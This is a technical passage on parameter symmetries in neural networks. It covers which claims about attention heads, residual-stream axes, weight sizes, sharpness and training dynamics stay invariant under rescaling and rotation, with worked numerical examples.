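Replacing "neuron 37" with "some neuron" made the claim about a neuron invariant, but the same change does not work for a query coordinate. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 for plural tokens and 0 for singular ones, and the second varies with something else. If we replace the two coordinates with their sum and their difference, no coordinate tracks plurals any more. We can still claim that some weighted sum of the query's coordinates tracks plurals, but this means only that the query linearly encodes whether the token is plural.

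The effect of deleting a query coordinate also differs between equivalent heads. Setting the first coordinate to zero lowers the score from 5 to 2 in the original head, but from 5 to −4 in the mixed one. Deleting a ReLU neuron, by contrast, has the same effect in every equivalent network.

### The two products

A head's attention score equals xᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)y, so it depends on the query and key matrices only through their product. Likewise, the value and output matrices matter only through W_O W_V. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its analysis of small transformers on these products. The query-key product determines which tokens a head takes information from, and the value-output product determines what the head does with that information. Multiplying W_QᵀW_K on both sides by the token embedding matrix, transposed on the left, gives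 a table with one entry for each pair of vocabulary tokens, which a researcher can read without choosing any coordinates.

Elhage and colleagues note that running a model with these products instead of the separate matrices would be very inefficient. W_Q and W_K are a compact way to store their product. In a model with 768 residual coordinates and 64 query coordinates, the two matrices together hold 98,304 numbers, whereas their product holds 589,824.

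Even attention scores can contain redundancy. *Symmetries and Singularities* (Varadarajan, More and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score a token gives doesn't change the softmax output. Only the differences between those scores affect it. If a model adds a bias vector to every key, changing that bias therefore leaves the output the same, because it shifts all of a token's scores by the same amount.

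### The full symmetry group of attention

*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (Tran, Vo and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under mild conditions, the function of a single attention layer determines every head's query-key and value-output products, up to the order of the heads. The layer therefore has no symmetries that change these products, apart from reordering the heads. The main step in the proof shows that if heads with different query-key products have outputs that add up to zero on every input, each head's value-output product must be zero. This means that one such head cannot reproduce the combined output of others.

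Wang and Wang derive the same group differently. Each transformation in it combines one of the h! orderings of the h heads with two invertible matrices per head, one for queries and keys and one for values and outputs. Their theorem requires the weight matrices to have full column rank, so that no column is a linear combination of the others, and sets a condition on how inputs can control each head's attention. In tests on GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, transformations in the group preserved the outputs to machine precision, and those outside it caused large errors. The tests support the theorem but cannot prove it, because they covered only some of the possible transformations.

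The conditions exclude cases with additional symmetries. If two heads have the same query-key product, their attention patterns are always identical, so only the sum of their value-output products affects the output. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) merges such heads into one before analyzing what an outside observer can learn about the layer. A claim about what each such head contributes to the output would be variant, but two heads in a trained model should very rarely have exactly the same query-key product.

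Wang and Wang count over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a transformer with 110 million parameters. This matches 12 layers of 12 heads with 64 coordinates each, which give 2 × 12 × 12 × 64² = 1,179,648. Van Nierop counts 1,473,409 for a GPT-2 of the same shape. The difference, 293,761, equals the number of independent ways to rotate the residual stream. Wang and Wang's symmetry group omits these rotations.

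Their symmetry group also leaves out the feedforward layers. In a companion paper, *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*, Wang and Wang (2026) note that the attention symmetries don't change the feedforward weights, whose neurons have their own orderings. "Complete" in the first paper's title therefore applies only to attention.

Theorems about one layer do not settle what can be inferred about a whole model's layers from its outputs. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) described this question as open for deep networks with softmax attention.

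### How rotary position encoding shrinks the group

Llama, Qwen and many other current models represent word order with rotary position encoding, or RoPE. It groups the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The attention score then depends on how far apart two tokens are.

A symmetry now has to preserve the score at every distance, and the rescaling by 10 does not. Suppose two tokens are far enough apart that the key turns by 90 degrees relative to the query. The key (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3), and its score with (1, 2) is −1 + 6, which happens to be 5 again. The rescaled key (0.3, 1) becomes (−1, 0.3), and its score with (10, 2) is −10 + 0.6 = −9.4.

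In their 2026 paper on functional equivalence, Tran and colleagues work out which weight changes still leave a head's output the same under RoPE. We can turn each pair of query coordinates by any angle and rescale it, as long as we turn the matching key pair by the same angle and rescale it by the inverse factor. That leaves two free numbers per pair, so a head with 64 query coordinates has 64 dimensions of freedom between query and key, instead of the 4,096 it would have without RoPE. The freedom between value and output is unchanged because RoPE does not act there. An older method, which adds a position vector to each token before attention, removes no symmetries because it changes only the layer's input.

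RoPE therefore gives some claims about parts of a query empirical content. A single coordinate is still arbitrary, since we can rotate its pair by any angle. But no symmetry mixes one pair with another, and each pair rotates at a different speed. The claim "the fastest-rotating pair of query coordinates is twice as long for plural tokens as for singular ones" is invariant, and a researcher could check it by recording queries. However, a single query-key product no longer describes the head. W_QᵀW_K gives the score only for tokens at the same position, and every other distance has its own product, with a rotation between the two matrices.

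### Which claims about heads survive

As with neurons, reordering the heads in a layer changes their numbers and nothing else. The claim that some head in this layer attends mainly to the previous token is invariant, because the symmetries preserve every attention weight. The effect of deleting a head is also invariant, because deletion removes exactly what the head would have added to the residual stream.

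Most well-known claims about attention heads don't depend on the choice of query or value coordinates. For example, Elhage and colleagues found that "induction heads" explain how small attention-only models learn from earlier text, and that these heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. This description covers only where the head attends and what it writes, and changing the query or value coordinates changes neither.

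"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also reports hints that some heads erase information. If a vector z is an eigenvector of W_O W_V with eigenvalue −1, the head maps z to −z. When the head attends mostly to its own token, adding its output to the residual stream cancels most of z. A change of basis inside the head can change the individual entries of W_V and W_O, but it leaves the eigenvalues of W_O W_V the same. The claim "this head has large negative eigenvalues" therefore doesn't depend on the choice of that basis.

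Sharing weights between heads makes more comparisons between them meaningful. In grouped-query attention, several heads use the same keys and values but have their own queries. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that the heads in a group must share one change of basis. The claim that two of these heads have the same query for some token is therefore invariant. In ordinary attention, we could make that claim false by changing the coordinates of only one head.

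### Rotating the residual stream

Every layer reads from the residual stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to it by adding the result of another matrix multiplication. Elhage and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the stream has no privileged basis, meaning nothing in the architecture makes its coordinate axes special. If R is a rotation, we can replace every residual vector x with Rx, multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by R on the left, and multiply every matrix that reads from it by Rᵀ on the right. Since RᵀR is the identity, each layer reads the same values as before.

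Many models use RMS normalisation, which complicates this slightly. It divides a vector by the square root of the average of its squared coordinates, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale factor. A rotation doesn't affect the division, because it preserves length. The scale factors treat the coordinates separately, but we can multiply them into the matrices that read the result and then set them all to 1. (If a model uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score the next token, it then needs two separate copies, because the last scale factors belong only in the copy used for scoring.) After that, any rotation applied throughout the model leaves its outputs unchanged.

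Layer normalisation also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which van Nierop shows restricts us to rotations that leave the direction (1, 1, …, 1) fixed. Either way, we must use the same rotation throughout the model because residual connections link the layers. Van Nierop points out that we could choose a separate rotation for each layer if we added extra matrices to those connections.

Stretching the residual stream along one axis is not a symmetry, because it would change the lengths of different tokens' vectors by different factors, and the normalisation would then divide by the wrong amounts. Angles between residual-stream vectors are therefore invariant, unlike angles between queries.

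Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, gives an example of an invariant claim about directions in the residual stream. Oskin trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2, converted each layer's output and the final prediction into vocabulary scores, and compared them. At all twelve layers, attention's output was between 75 and 96 degrees from the prediction. Rotating the whole model turns the matrices that write to the stream and those that read from it together, so these angles stay the same.

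Oskin also tested whether the separation matters by turning the value vectors. A 10-degree turn towards the directions that the final layer reads damaged the predictions 64 times as much as a random turn of the same size. When each token kept its own turned value instead of receiving an average over tokens, the ratio fell to 1.05. Oskin infers that the separation protects the forming prediction from attention's averaging. The contrast weakens for larger turns, since a 40-degree turn is harmful in any direction.

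Models trained from different seeds shared the directions that the final layer reads. But after Oskin aligned the models by those directions, the frames of their intermediate concepts were still about 90 degrees apart, no closer than unrelated frames. The coordinate frame of the intermediate layers therefore seems as arbitrary as the symmetry suggests.

### Special axes in trained models

Tim Dettmers found that some residual-stream coordinates in large transformers have values up to 20 times as large as any other. If the axes were arbitrary in every respect, a large feature would normally spread over many coordinates. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Caples and Neuhaus note that, according to mathematical theories of the transformer, no dimension should be more important than the rest.

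Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 in a batch of about 131,000 tokens. A typical layer had between 20 and 60 outliers. The threshold of 6 is somewhat arbitrary because normalisation removes the stream's overall scale, so they also used kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are regardless of scale. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. The kurtosis of the model's coordinates was far higher, but after a random rotation it was almost exactly 3.

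They then eliminated the possible causes one at a time:

- Layer normalisation depends on the axes, so they replaced it with a version that does not. The model performed equally well, and its outliers were if anything more extreme.
- Computers store numbers with limited precision, which might favour keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. The team rotated a trained model at random. The loss, about 3.02, changed by much less than it does between random seeds.
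- To test precision during training, they trained models with fixed rotations inserted wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream. These models learned as well as the original, and their residual streams had no special axes.

In the last experiment, the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates used for the layers' calculations if all layers shared the same rotation, but almost vanished if each layer had its own. This suggests that the tails come from something in training that acts on the coordinates of the stored weights. The leading candidate was Adam, the most common training algorithm for transformers.

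Two models that differ only by a rotation train differently under Adam, because Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the typical size of that weight's gradient. If the first gradient for two weights is (3, 4), plain gradient descent moves them in proportion to (3, 4), but Adam moves both by about the same amount, in proportion to (1, 1). If the coordinates are rotated so that the gradient becomes (5, 0), gradient descent makes the same movement, described in the new coordinates. Adam moves in proportion to (1, 0), whereas the rotated version of its earlier step would be (1.4, −0.2).

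Elhage and colleagues said they had not conclusively shown that Adam causes the outliers. Later work changed the optimiser directly, which is better evidence than ruling out other causes. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduced OrthoAdam, which computes Adam's running averages in a rotated basis, and reports that it effectively eliminates the outliers. *S2D* (2026) cites other work in which models trained with Adam reached an excess kurtosis above 100, while models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent stayed much lower. These results make Adam the likely main cause.

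### Large directions and large coordinates

The statement "coordinate 5 has very large values" combines two claims. The first is that the model's activations are very large in some direction. A rotation changes this direction but does not remove it, so the claim is invariant once we drop the coordinate's number. The second is that the direction lies along a coordinate axis, which is true of the trained model but false of almost every rotated copy. This second claim is about how training works, and we can't learn anything about the model's function from it.

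Trained models can depend heavily on such directions. *BERT Busters* (2021) disabled a few outlier dimensions in BERT and related models, changing less than 0.0001% of their parameters, and performance dropped sharply, though the size of the drop varied by model. This is consistent with the finding that models train equally well without outliers, because a network can rely on a feature that a different training run would not have produced.

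BERT is also a special case because it applies layer normalisation to the stream itself after each layer. The normalisation's scale factors multiply the vector that later layers add to, so we cannot absorb them into the reading matrices, and rotation is no longer an exact symmetry. BERT's architecture, as well as its training, therefore makes the axes of its stream special. *BERT Busters* attributes the outliers partly to these scale factors.

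The axes also differ from random directions in less extreme ways. de Varda and colleagues recorded the residual streams of 12 language models on 627 sentences. They matched each coordinate of one model to the most correlated coordinate of another, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but the original axes had the higher correlation in all 12 pairs of models. In most models, the original axes also matched linguistic features, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, better than rotated ones did.

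However, the best rotation they found matched far better than the original axes in every comparison. They call the axes "partially canonical". Most of what these models represent therefore does not line up with single coordinates, and a researcher who studies only the coordinates will miss it.

In models that differed only in their random seed and data order, the advantage of the original axes rose from about 0.003 before training, which was not statistically significant, to 0.014 at the end. It grew most in the later part of training. This fits the view that the optimiser creates the special axes. De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam may also pass the tuning of feedforward neurons on to a residual coordinate that receives most of its input from a few of them, but they have not tested this.

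### Why a rotation matters when numbers are rounded

A special axis makes no difference to a model's exact outputs, but it can matter a great deal when the model uses less precise numbers. Quantisation saves memory and time by storing each weight or activation in a few bits. A simple 4-bit scheme represents a vector's coordinates as whole multiples, from −7 to 7, of one step size. The largest coordinate sets the step size, so an outlier makes it too coarse for the other coordinates.

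Suppose two tokens have residual vectors (7, 0.4) and (7, −0.4). With a rounding step of 1, both vectors round to (7, 0), so the difference between them is lost. If we first rotate by 45 degrees (with a reflection, which is also a symmetry), the first vector becomes about (5.23, 4.67). The step falls to 0.75, and the vector rounds to (5.23, 4.49). Reversing the rotation gives (6.87, 0.53) for the first token and (6.87, −0.53) for the second. The tokens remain distinct, and the rounding error falls from 0.4 to 0.18.

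The benefit of a random rotation grows with the number of coordinates. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates, the rotation spreads out an outlier of size 36 so that it typically contributes about 1 to each coordinate.

Several compression methods use this freedom. QuaRot applies random rotations before rounding, and SpinQuant trains the rotations to reduce the damage from rounding. SliceGPT rotates the stream so that some coordinates vary little, then deletes them to shrink the model. SliceGPT gives each layer its own rotation by adding matrices to the connections that bypass the layer, as in van Nierop's extension. OrthoAdam and *S2D* are instead meant to prevent outliers from forming during training.

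These methods are evidence against the view that claims about variant quantities have no empirical content. As long as arithmetic is exact, the claim "this coordinate is an outlier" has no consequences for the model's outputs, because the rotated model gives the same ones. But the claim also predicts that the original model will lose more accuracy than the rotated one when we round both to 4 bits. Rounding does not commute with rotation, so two models in the same orbit compute different functions after rounding. The prediction concerns outputs, so even somebody who accepts only behavioural evidence can test it.

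### When cosine similarity depends on the basis

Researchers often judge whether two vectors represent similar things by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The queries (1, 2) and (2, −1) have a similarity of 0. The rescaling that multiplies the first query coordinate by 10 leaves the head's attention weights unchanged, but it turns these queries into (10, 2) and (20, −1), which have a similarity of 0.97.

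Cain gives the general formula. If an invertible matrix D multiplies every activation vector, the new cosine similarity between u and v is

uᵀGv / (√(uᵀGu) √(vᵀGv)), where G = DᵀD

The matrix G acts as a metric, a rule for measuring lengths and angles. If D is a rotation, the similarity is unchanged because G is the identity matrix, but stretching or shearing generally changes it. In Cain's digit classifier, similarities changed by an average of 0.13, and in a small network trained on CIFAR-10 they changed by 0.05.

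Cain concludes that researchers should use invariant quantities or explicitly chosen coordinates. This is right where any invertible change of coordinates is allowed, as it is for values and, without RoPE, for queries and keys. But cosine similarity is not arbitrary in a residual stream with RMS normalisation, because the allowed changes there are rotations and a change of overall scale, which preserve angles. The table shows how this works for several quantities in a model without RoPE.

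| Quantity | After a change of basis inside a head | After a rotation of the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinate of a query | Changes | Same |
| Cosine similarity of two queries | Changes | Same |
| Entries of W_QᵀW_K | Same | Change |
| Eigenvalues of W_O W_V | Same | Same |
| One coordinate of the residual stream | Same | Changes |
| Cosine similarity of two residual-stream vectors | Same | Same |

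Cosine similarity also depends on where a researcher records the vectors. Two normalised vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a similarity of 0. If the model then multiplies the first coordinate by a learned scale factor of 3, they become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a similarity of 0.8. Since we can move this factor into the next matrix without changing any output, the similarity is invariant when measured on the stream itself but not when measured after the scale factors.

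Where angles are arbitrary, a researcher can fix them by convention. Cain discusses whitening, which transforms the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions over some dataset. This is a form of gauge fixing, which means choosing a standard representative from each orbit. Applying an invertible matrix before whitening can only rotate the whitened vectors, so their cosine similarities don't change. These similarities still depend on the dataset, so researchers should say which dataset they used when they make claims about them.

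A measure can ignore too many transformations. Comparisons based on distances between activation vectors ignore rotations, so they cannot detect the slight preference for the original axes that de Varda and colleagues found.

### Working only with relations

In *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, J. François and L. Ravera propose removing the arbitrary coordinates by replacing the tokens' vectors with their Gram matrix, the table of dot products between every pair of tokens. For tokens at (1, 2) and (3, 1), the dot product of each token with itself is 5 and 10 respectively, and their dot product with each other is 5. Rotating both by 90 degrees moves them to (−2, 1) and (−1, 3) but leaves the table unchanged. In the proposed form of attention, a learned function calculates each score from the table's entries. For the weights, they use the products W_QᵀW_K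 and W_O W_V, and they suggest training methods that never move along an orbit.

The idea comes from the dressing field method in physics, which builds invariant quantities by describing some fields relative to others. The paper explicitly calls this an analogy and says that transformers don't have gauge symmetries in the field-theoretic sense. It reports no benchmarks, so it isn't yet known whether relational training would be faster or more accurate.

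Their account needs two corrections. First, rotations are not the only changes to queries and keys that preserve the score, although they allow only rotations because the score is a dot product. Changing (1, 2) and (3, 1) to (10, 2) and (0.3, 1) is not a rotation, but it preserves the score because the key changes in the opposite way to the query. Their choice of W_QᵀW_K is still sound, because it is invariant under this larger group too. Second, the feedforward layers break the rotation symmetry of the stream, as they say, only if the weights stay fixed. Elhage and colleagues rotated a complete model, including its feedforward layers, by changing the weights to match.

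A more serious difficulty is that relations among tokens are not enough to predict a word. Suppose the final layer scores some word by the first coordinate of the stream, so the token at (1, 2) gives that word a score of 1. If we rotate the tokens but not the final layer, the token moves to (−2, 1) and the score becomes −2, although the Gram matrix has not changed. The Gram matrix omits how the tokens are oriented relative to the directions that the final layer reads, just as the distances within each of Rovelli's fleets omit the distance between the fleets. A relational description of a transformer therefore has to include relations between activations and weights.

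## Claims about the size of weights

Most claims about neurons still hold if we drop the neuron's number, but no similar change fixes the claim "this weight is large, so it matters", because rescaling changes the weight's size. In the example network, the outgoing weights of h1 and h2 are 3 and 1 in the original setting and 0.3 and 1 in the rescaled one. If a researcher deletes the neuron with the smallest outgoing weight, the original network loses h2 and its output at (2, 1) falls from 10 to 9, while the rescaled network loses h1 and its output at (2, 1) falls from 10 to 1.

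We can give any non-zero weight attached to a ReLU neuron any size by choosing the scaling factor, and the function stays the same, so the emptiness argument is strongest here. Rescaling does preserve a few comparisons. The incoming weights of h1 are 2 and −1 in one setting and 20 and −10 in the other, so the weight from x1 is twice the size of the weight from x2 in both. In deeper layers even this ratio can change, because we can rescale the neurons of the previous layer separately. Rescaling never changes whether a weight is exactly zero.

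### Scoring weights by the paths through them

Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights, so it depends on the weights' sizes, which rescaling changes. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for each weight, called path-magnitude, that rescaling does not change. It uses the product of the weights along each path. In the example network, these products are 6, −3, 0 and 1. The sum of their absolute values is the path norm, here 10. A weight's path-magnitude is the part of this sum that comes from paths through that weight.

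| Weight | Original value | Rescaled value | Path-magnitude in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 to h1 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| x2 to h1 | −1 | −10 | 3 |
| x2 to h2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| h1 to output | 3 | 0.3 | 9 |
| h2 to output | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the rescaled network, the smallest non-zero weight is the one from h1 to the output, which has the highest path-magnitude of all.

The score also limits how much deleting weights can change the output. Gonon and colleagues prove that the change is at most the sum of the deleted weights' scores, multiplied by the largest input value (or by 1, if every input is smaller than 1). For example, deleting the outgoing weight of h1 changes the output by 3 × ReLU(2x1 − x2), which reaches the limit of 9 at the input (1, −1).

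A large network has too many paths to list, but one pass through the network computes the path norm, and automatic differentiation then gives every weight's score at once. Scoring the 12 million weights of ResNet-18, an image classifier, took 32 milliseconds this way, compared with 3.2 milliseconds by magnitude.

To test the score, Gonon and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet and deleted 10% to 80% of its weights. They reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training and trained again. Pruning by path-magnitude and by plain magnitude gave the same final accuracy. When the researchers randomly rescaled the trained network before pruning, path-magnitude selected the same weights, while plain magnitude selected different ones and accuracy dropped sharply.

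The equal accuracy in the first test suggests that ordinary training leaves weights at scales where magnitude is a reasonable guide. The second test shows that how well magnitude works as a guide depends on the scales of the weights, not on the function the network computes.

An invariant score can still be a poor measure of importance. Path-magnitude does not depend on whether a neuron is ever active. If x2 were more than twice x1 on all the data, h1 would always be zero and deleting it would not change the network's outputs on that data, even though its outgoing weight has a score of 9. The theory also does not cover attention.

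Wanda, a pruning method that scores each weight by its magnitude times the size of its input activation, is partly invariant to rescaling. Rescaling a neuron multiplies its activations by some factor and divides its outgoing weights by the same factor, so the scores of the outgoing weights don't change. It also multiplies the scores of the incoming weights by that factor. Rescaling therefore preserves the ranking of one neuron's incoming weights but can change rankings across neurons.

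### Flat and sharp minima

Machine-learning researchers have long argued about sharpness, a quantity that depends on the size of the weights. Training adjusts a network's weights to reach a minimum of the loss. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the weights change slightly, and sharp if it rises steeply. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested in the 1990s that networks at flat minima generalise better, that is, do better on new data. Later experiments seemed to support this. For example, Nitish Keskar and colleagues found in 2016 that training on large batches of data led to both sharper minima and worse generalisation.

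The smallest example has two weights, v and w, and the loss

L = (vw − 2)²/2

This is the loss of a network with one hidden ReLU neuron, an input of 1 and a target output of 2, as long as w is positive. The settings v = w = √2 and v = 0.2, w = 10 both have zero loss, and rescaling turns one into the other, so the network computes the same function with either setting.

The loss surface curves much more sharply around the second setting than around the first. If we add 0.1 to v, the loss rises to 0.01 in the first setting and to 0.5 in the second. The usual measure of sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. At any minimum of this loss it equals v² + w², which is 4 in the first setting and 100.04 in the second. The other eigenvalue is zero, because the loss does not change along the orbit. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias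 in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* attributes such flat directions partly to the representation rather than the predictor.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, turned this observation into a general argument against using flatness to explain generalisation. They considered several definitions of flatness for ReLU networks:

- If we define sharpness as the largest curvature, then every minimum with any curvature at all has an equivalent whose curvature is as large as we like.
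- Sharpness can also mean the highest loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. We can then shrink the incoming weights until zero lies within that distance. Setting them to zero gives a network with a constant output, which usually has a high loss.
- If flatness is the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays low, every minimum is infinitely flat. In the example with v and w, this region is a strip along the curve vw = 2. The strip gets narrower as it goes on, but its area is still infinite.

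A measure that allows for a few large eigenvalues has the same problem, because rescaling a deep network can make many eigenvalues large at once. Dinh and colleagues could not construct a similar counterexample for a measure that uses only a random subset of directions.

Dinh and colleagues' argument has the same form as the emptiness argument. How well a network generalises depends only on its behaviour, so two weight settings in the same orbit generalise equally well, however much their sharpness differs. Sharpness, as usually defined, therefore cannot by itself determine generalisation. It could still correlate with generalisation among trained networks, because training reaches only some points on each orbit. Dinh and colleagues accept that networks that generalised well had tended to be flatter in experiments.

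Dinh and colleagues also go beyond parameter symmetries. We could describe the same networks with new parameters, such as the cube of each weight, and make almost any minimum sharp or flat. This freedom is wider than the one in the emptiness argument because it changes the coordinates in which training takes place. They conclude that a claim about flatness means little unless we specify the parameters.

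### Measures of sharpness that ignore rescaling

One repair is to measure each change relative to the size of the weight that changes. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, study a measure of this type called adaptive sharpness, which Jungmin Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021. In its worst-case form it is

max L(θ + δ) − L(θ), over all changes δ with ‖δ/|θ|‖ ≤ ρ

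where the division applies to each weight separately and ρ sets the size of the allowed changes.

Suppose each weight in the small example can change by up to 10%. The loss is highest when both weights increase by 10%, which makes the output 2 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 2.42 and the loss 0.42²/2, or about 0.088. This calculation uses only the product vw, so the worst-case loss is the same for both settings. For very small changes, we can multiply each entry of the Hessian by the sizes of the two weights it concerns. The largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix is 8 in both settings.

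This repair works for symmetries that multiply each weight by a number. Attention has many other symmetries, since an invertible matrix can mix the coordinates of queries and keys. *Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) argues that these symmetries make earlier sharpness measures fail for transformers. It instead defines sharpness on a quotient, a space in which each orbit is a single point.

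Another approach measures distance between weight settings with the Fisher information matrix, which measures a change in the weights by how much it alters the network's predicted probabilities. Moving along an orbit then counts as zero distance. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses this matrix to define a sharpness that is invariant in theory. In practice researchers have to estimate the matrix, and according to the paper, the estimate is not exactly invariant.

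### Whether the repaired measures predict generalisation

An invariant measure of sharpness avoids Dinh and colleagues' objection, but it may still be unrelated to generalisation. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested for a relationship on a larger scale than earlier studies, which had mostly used small image datasets. They distinguished a strong hypothesis, that sharpness and generalisation are highly correlated, from a weak one, that the least sharp models generalise well even if some sharper ones do too.

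One study used 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet with different settings. The rank correlation between adaptive sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative, whereas the flat-minima hypothesis predicts a positive one. The study also included pretrained models fine-tuned for specific image and language tasks. Overall, sharpness correlated more closely with training choices such as the learning rate than with generalisation. In several cases, sharper models did better on data that differed from the training data.

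More recent papers disagree about how sharpness relates to generalisation. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* reports that its measure tracks generalisation across training algorithms, batch sizes and learning rates on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where ordinary sharpness does not. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a measure based on the entropy of the Hessian, which describes how curvature is spread across directions. It reports that the measure correlates strongly with generalisation and that training to reduce it beat other methods that penalise sharpness. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025), however, finds that in synthetic tasks, models can generalise perfectly whether they are sharp or flat.

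The positive results come from papers that introduce the measures they test, and MNIST and CIFAR-10 are small datasets of the kind on which earlier measures also looked good. The negative result on transformers is broader, but it concerns adaptive sharpness, which does not account for most of attention's symmetries. A better measure might correlate with generalisation in transformers. Current evidence does not support a general rule that flat minima generalise better, even with an invariant definition of flatness.

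### How scale affects the next training step

The size of a weight can greatly affect how a network continues to learn. For example, suppose the network f = v × ReLU(wx) is trained on the input x = 1 with the target 2 and the same squared-error loss as before. It outputs 1 both when w = v = 1 and when w = 10 and v = 0.1.

Gradient descent changes each weight by the step size times the slope of the loss, in the downhill direction. For v this change is 0.01 × (2 − f) × w if the step size is 0.01, and for w it is 0.01 × (2 − f) × v. One step therefore has these results:

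| Starting weights | Weights after one step | Output after one step |
|---|---|---|
| w = 1, v = 1 | w = 1.01, v = 1.01 | 1.0201 |
| w = 10, v = 0.1 | w = 10.001, v = 0.2 | 2.0002 |

The second network almost reaches the target at once, while the first has barely moved. For a small step, the output changes by about the step size times (2 − f)(v² + w²), so v² + w², which determines the curvature at a minimum, also determines how fast the network learns. With a step size of 0.03, the large sum would make the second network overshoot to about 4.

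The two networks computed the same function before the step but compute different functions after it. So whether w is much larger than v does matter for outputs, if we include outputs after further training. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) makes the general point that equivalent starting weights usually follow different trajectories, even if the steps are infinitely small.

A gauge transformation in physics turns one solution of Maxwell's equations into another, but rescaling does not generally turn one training run into another. Suppose we multiply w by 10 and divide v by 10, train for one step, and then reverse the rescaling. We end with w = 1.0001 and v = 2, whereas without rescaling both would be 1.01. *Noether's Learning Dynamics* (2021) points out that a symmetry of the loss need not be a symmetry of the learning process. Quantities that change under a symmetry are undetectable only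 if the symmetry also holds for the process of measuring them, and rescaling is not a symmetry of ordinary training.

Some training methods use this difference and others remove it. Zhao and colleagues describe teleportation methods, which move the weights along an orbit to a point with a larger gradient and continue training from there. Path-SGD, which Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues proposed in 2015, instead penalises changes in the products of weights along paths. In our small network, changing v by some amount changes the product by w times as much, so the method divides the gradient for v by w² and, similarly, the gradient for w by v². One step with the same step size then takes the first setting to w = 1.01 and v = 1.01 and the second to w = 10.1 and v = 0.101, and both output 1.0201.

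A claim that a weight's size affects learning is thus incomplete until we name the training method. It is true of gradient descent in this example and false of Path-SGD. (Adam's effect on the residual stream is another case in which the method matters.)

### A conserved difference and what breaks it

Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. In the small network, it changes w at the rate (2 − f)v and v at the rate (2 − f)w. The rate of change of w² − v² is then

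2w(2 − f)v − 2v(2 − f)w = 0

So w² − v² keeps its initial value throughout training. If w and v both start at 1, the difference is 0 and both end at √2. If they start at 10 and 0.1, the difference is 99.99 and they end at about 10.0 and 0.2. Both networks learn to output 2, but the second network's minimum is about 25 times as sharp.

*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) derives conserved quantities from the symmetries of the loss, much as physicists use Noether's theorem to derive conservation laws. For each ReLU neuron, gradient flow conserves the sum of the squared incoming weights (including the bias) minus the sum of the squared outgoing weights. This is because the loss does not change along the orbit, so the gradient is always perpendicular to it and gradient flow never moves the weights in that direction.

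The conserved difference is itself variant, since it is 0 at one of the two starting points and 99.99 at the other. We therefore can't use it to learn anything about the function the network computes at that moment. We can use it to learn where on the orbit training began, which is part of the network's history.

Real training breaks the conservation law in two ways. First, its steps have a finite size. In the step from w = 10 and v = 0.1, the difference falls from 99.99 to 99.98. Second, training often includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. Kunin and colleagues show that, ignoring the effect of finite steps, weight decay of strength λ multiplies the difference by exp(−2λt) after a training time t. Their formula combining both effects almost perfectly matched measurements on VGG-16, an image classifier with many layers. When weight decay was strong, the difference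 shrank exponentially towards zero.

Weight decay favours balanced scales because it acts like a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which rescaling changes. Among settings with vw = 2, v² + w² is smallest when v and w are equal. It is 4 at v = w = √2 and 100.04 at v = 0.2 and w = 10, so networks with the same original loss can have different penalties.

Finite steps can also favour balance when they are large. Near a minimum, gradient descent is stable only if the step size times the largest curvature is at most 2. With a step size of 0.03, this product is 0.12 at the balanced minimum and about 3 at v = 0.2, w = 10, so training cannot settle at the second. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, study what happens near this limit for the same loss. The weights oscillate, and while they do so, their average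 path drifts towards balance. The drift stops when the oscillation does, which generally leaves some imbalance. For a target of y and a step size of η, every stable endpoint satisfies

|w² − v²| ≤ 2√(1/η² − y²)

With a target of 2 and a step size of 0.03, the difference can be at most about 66.5.

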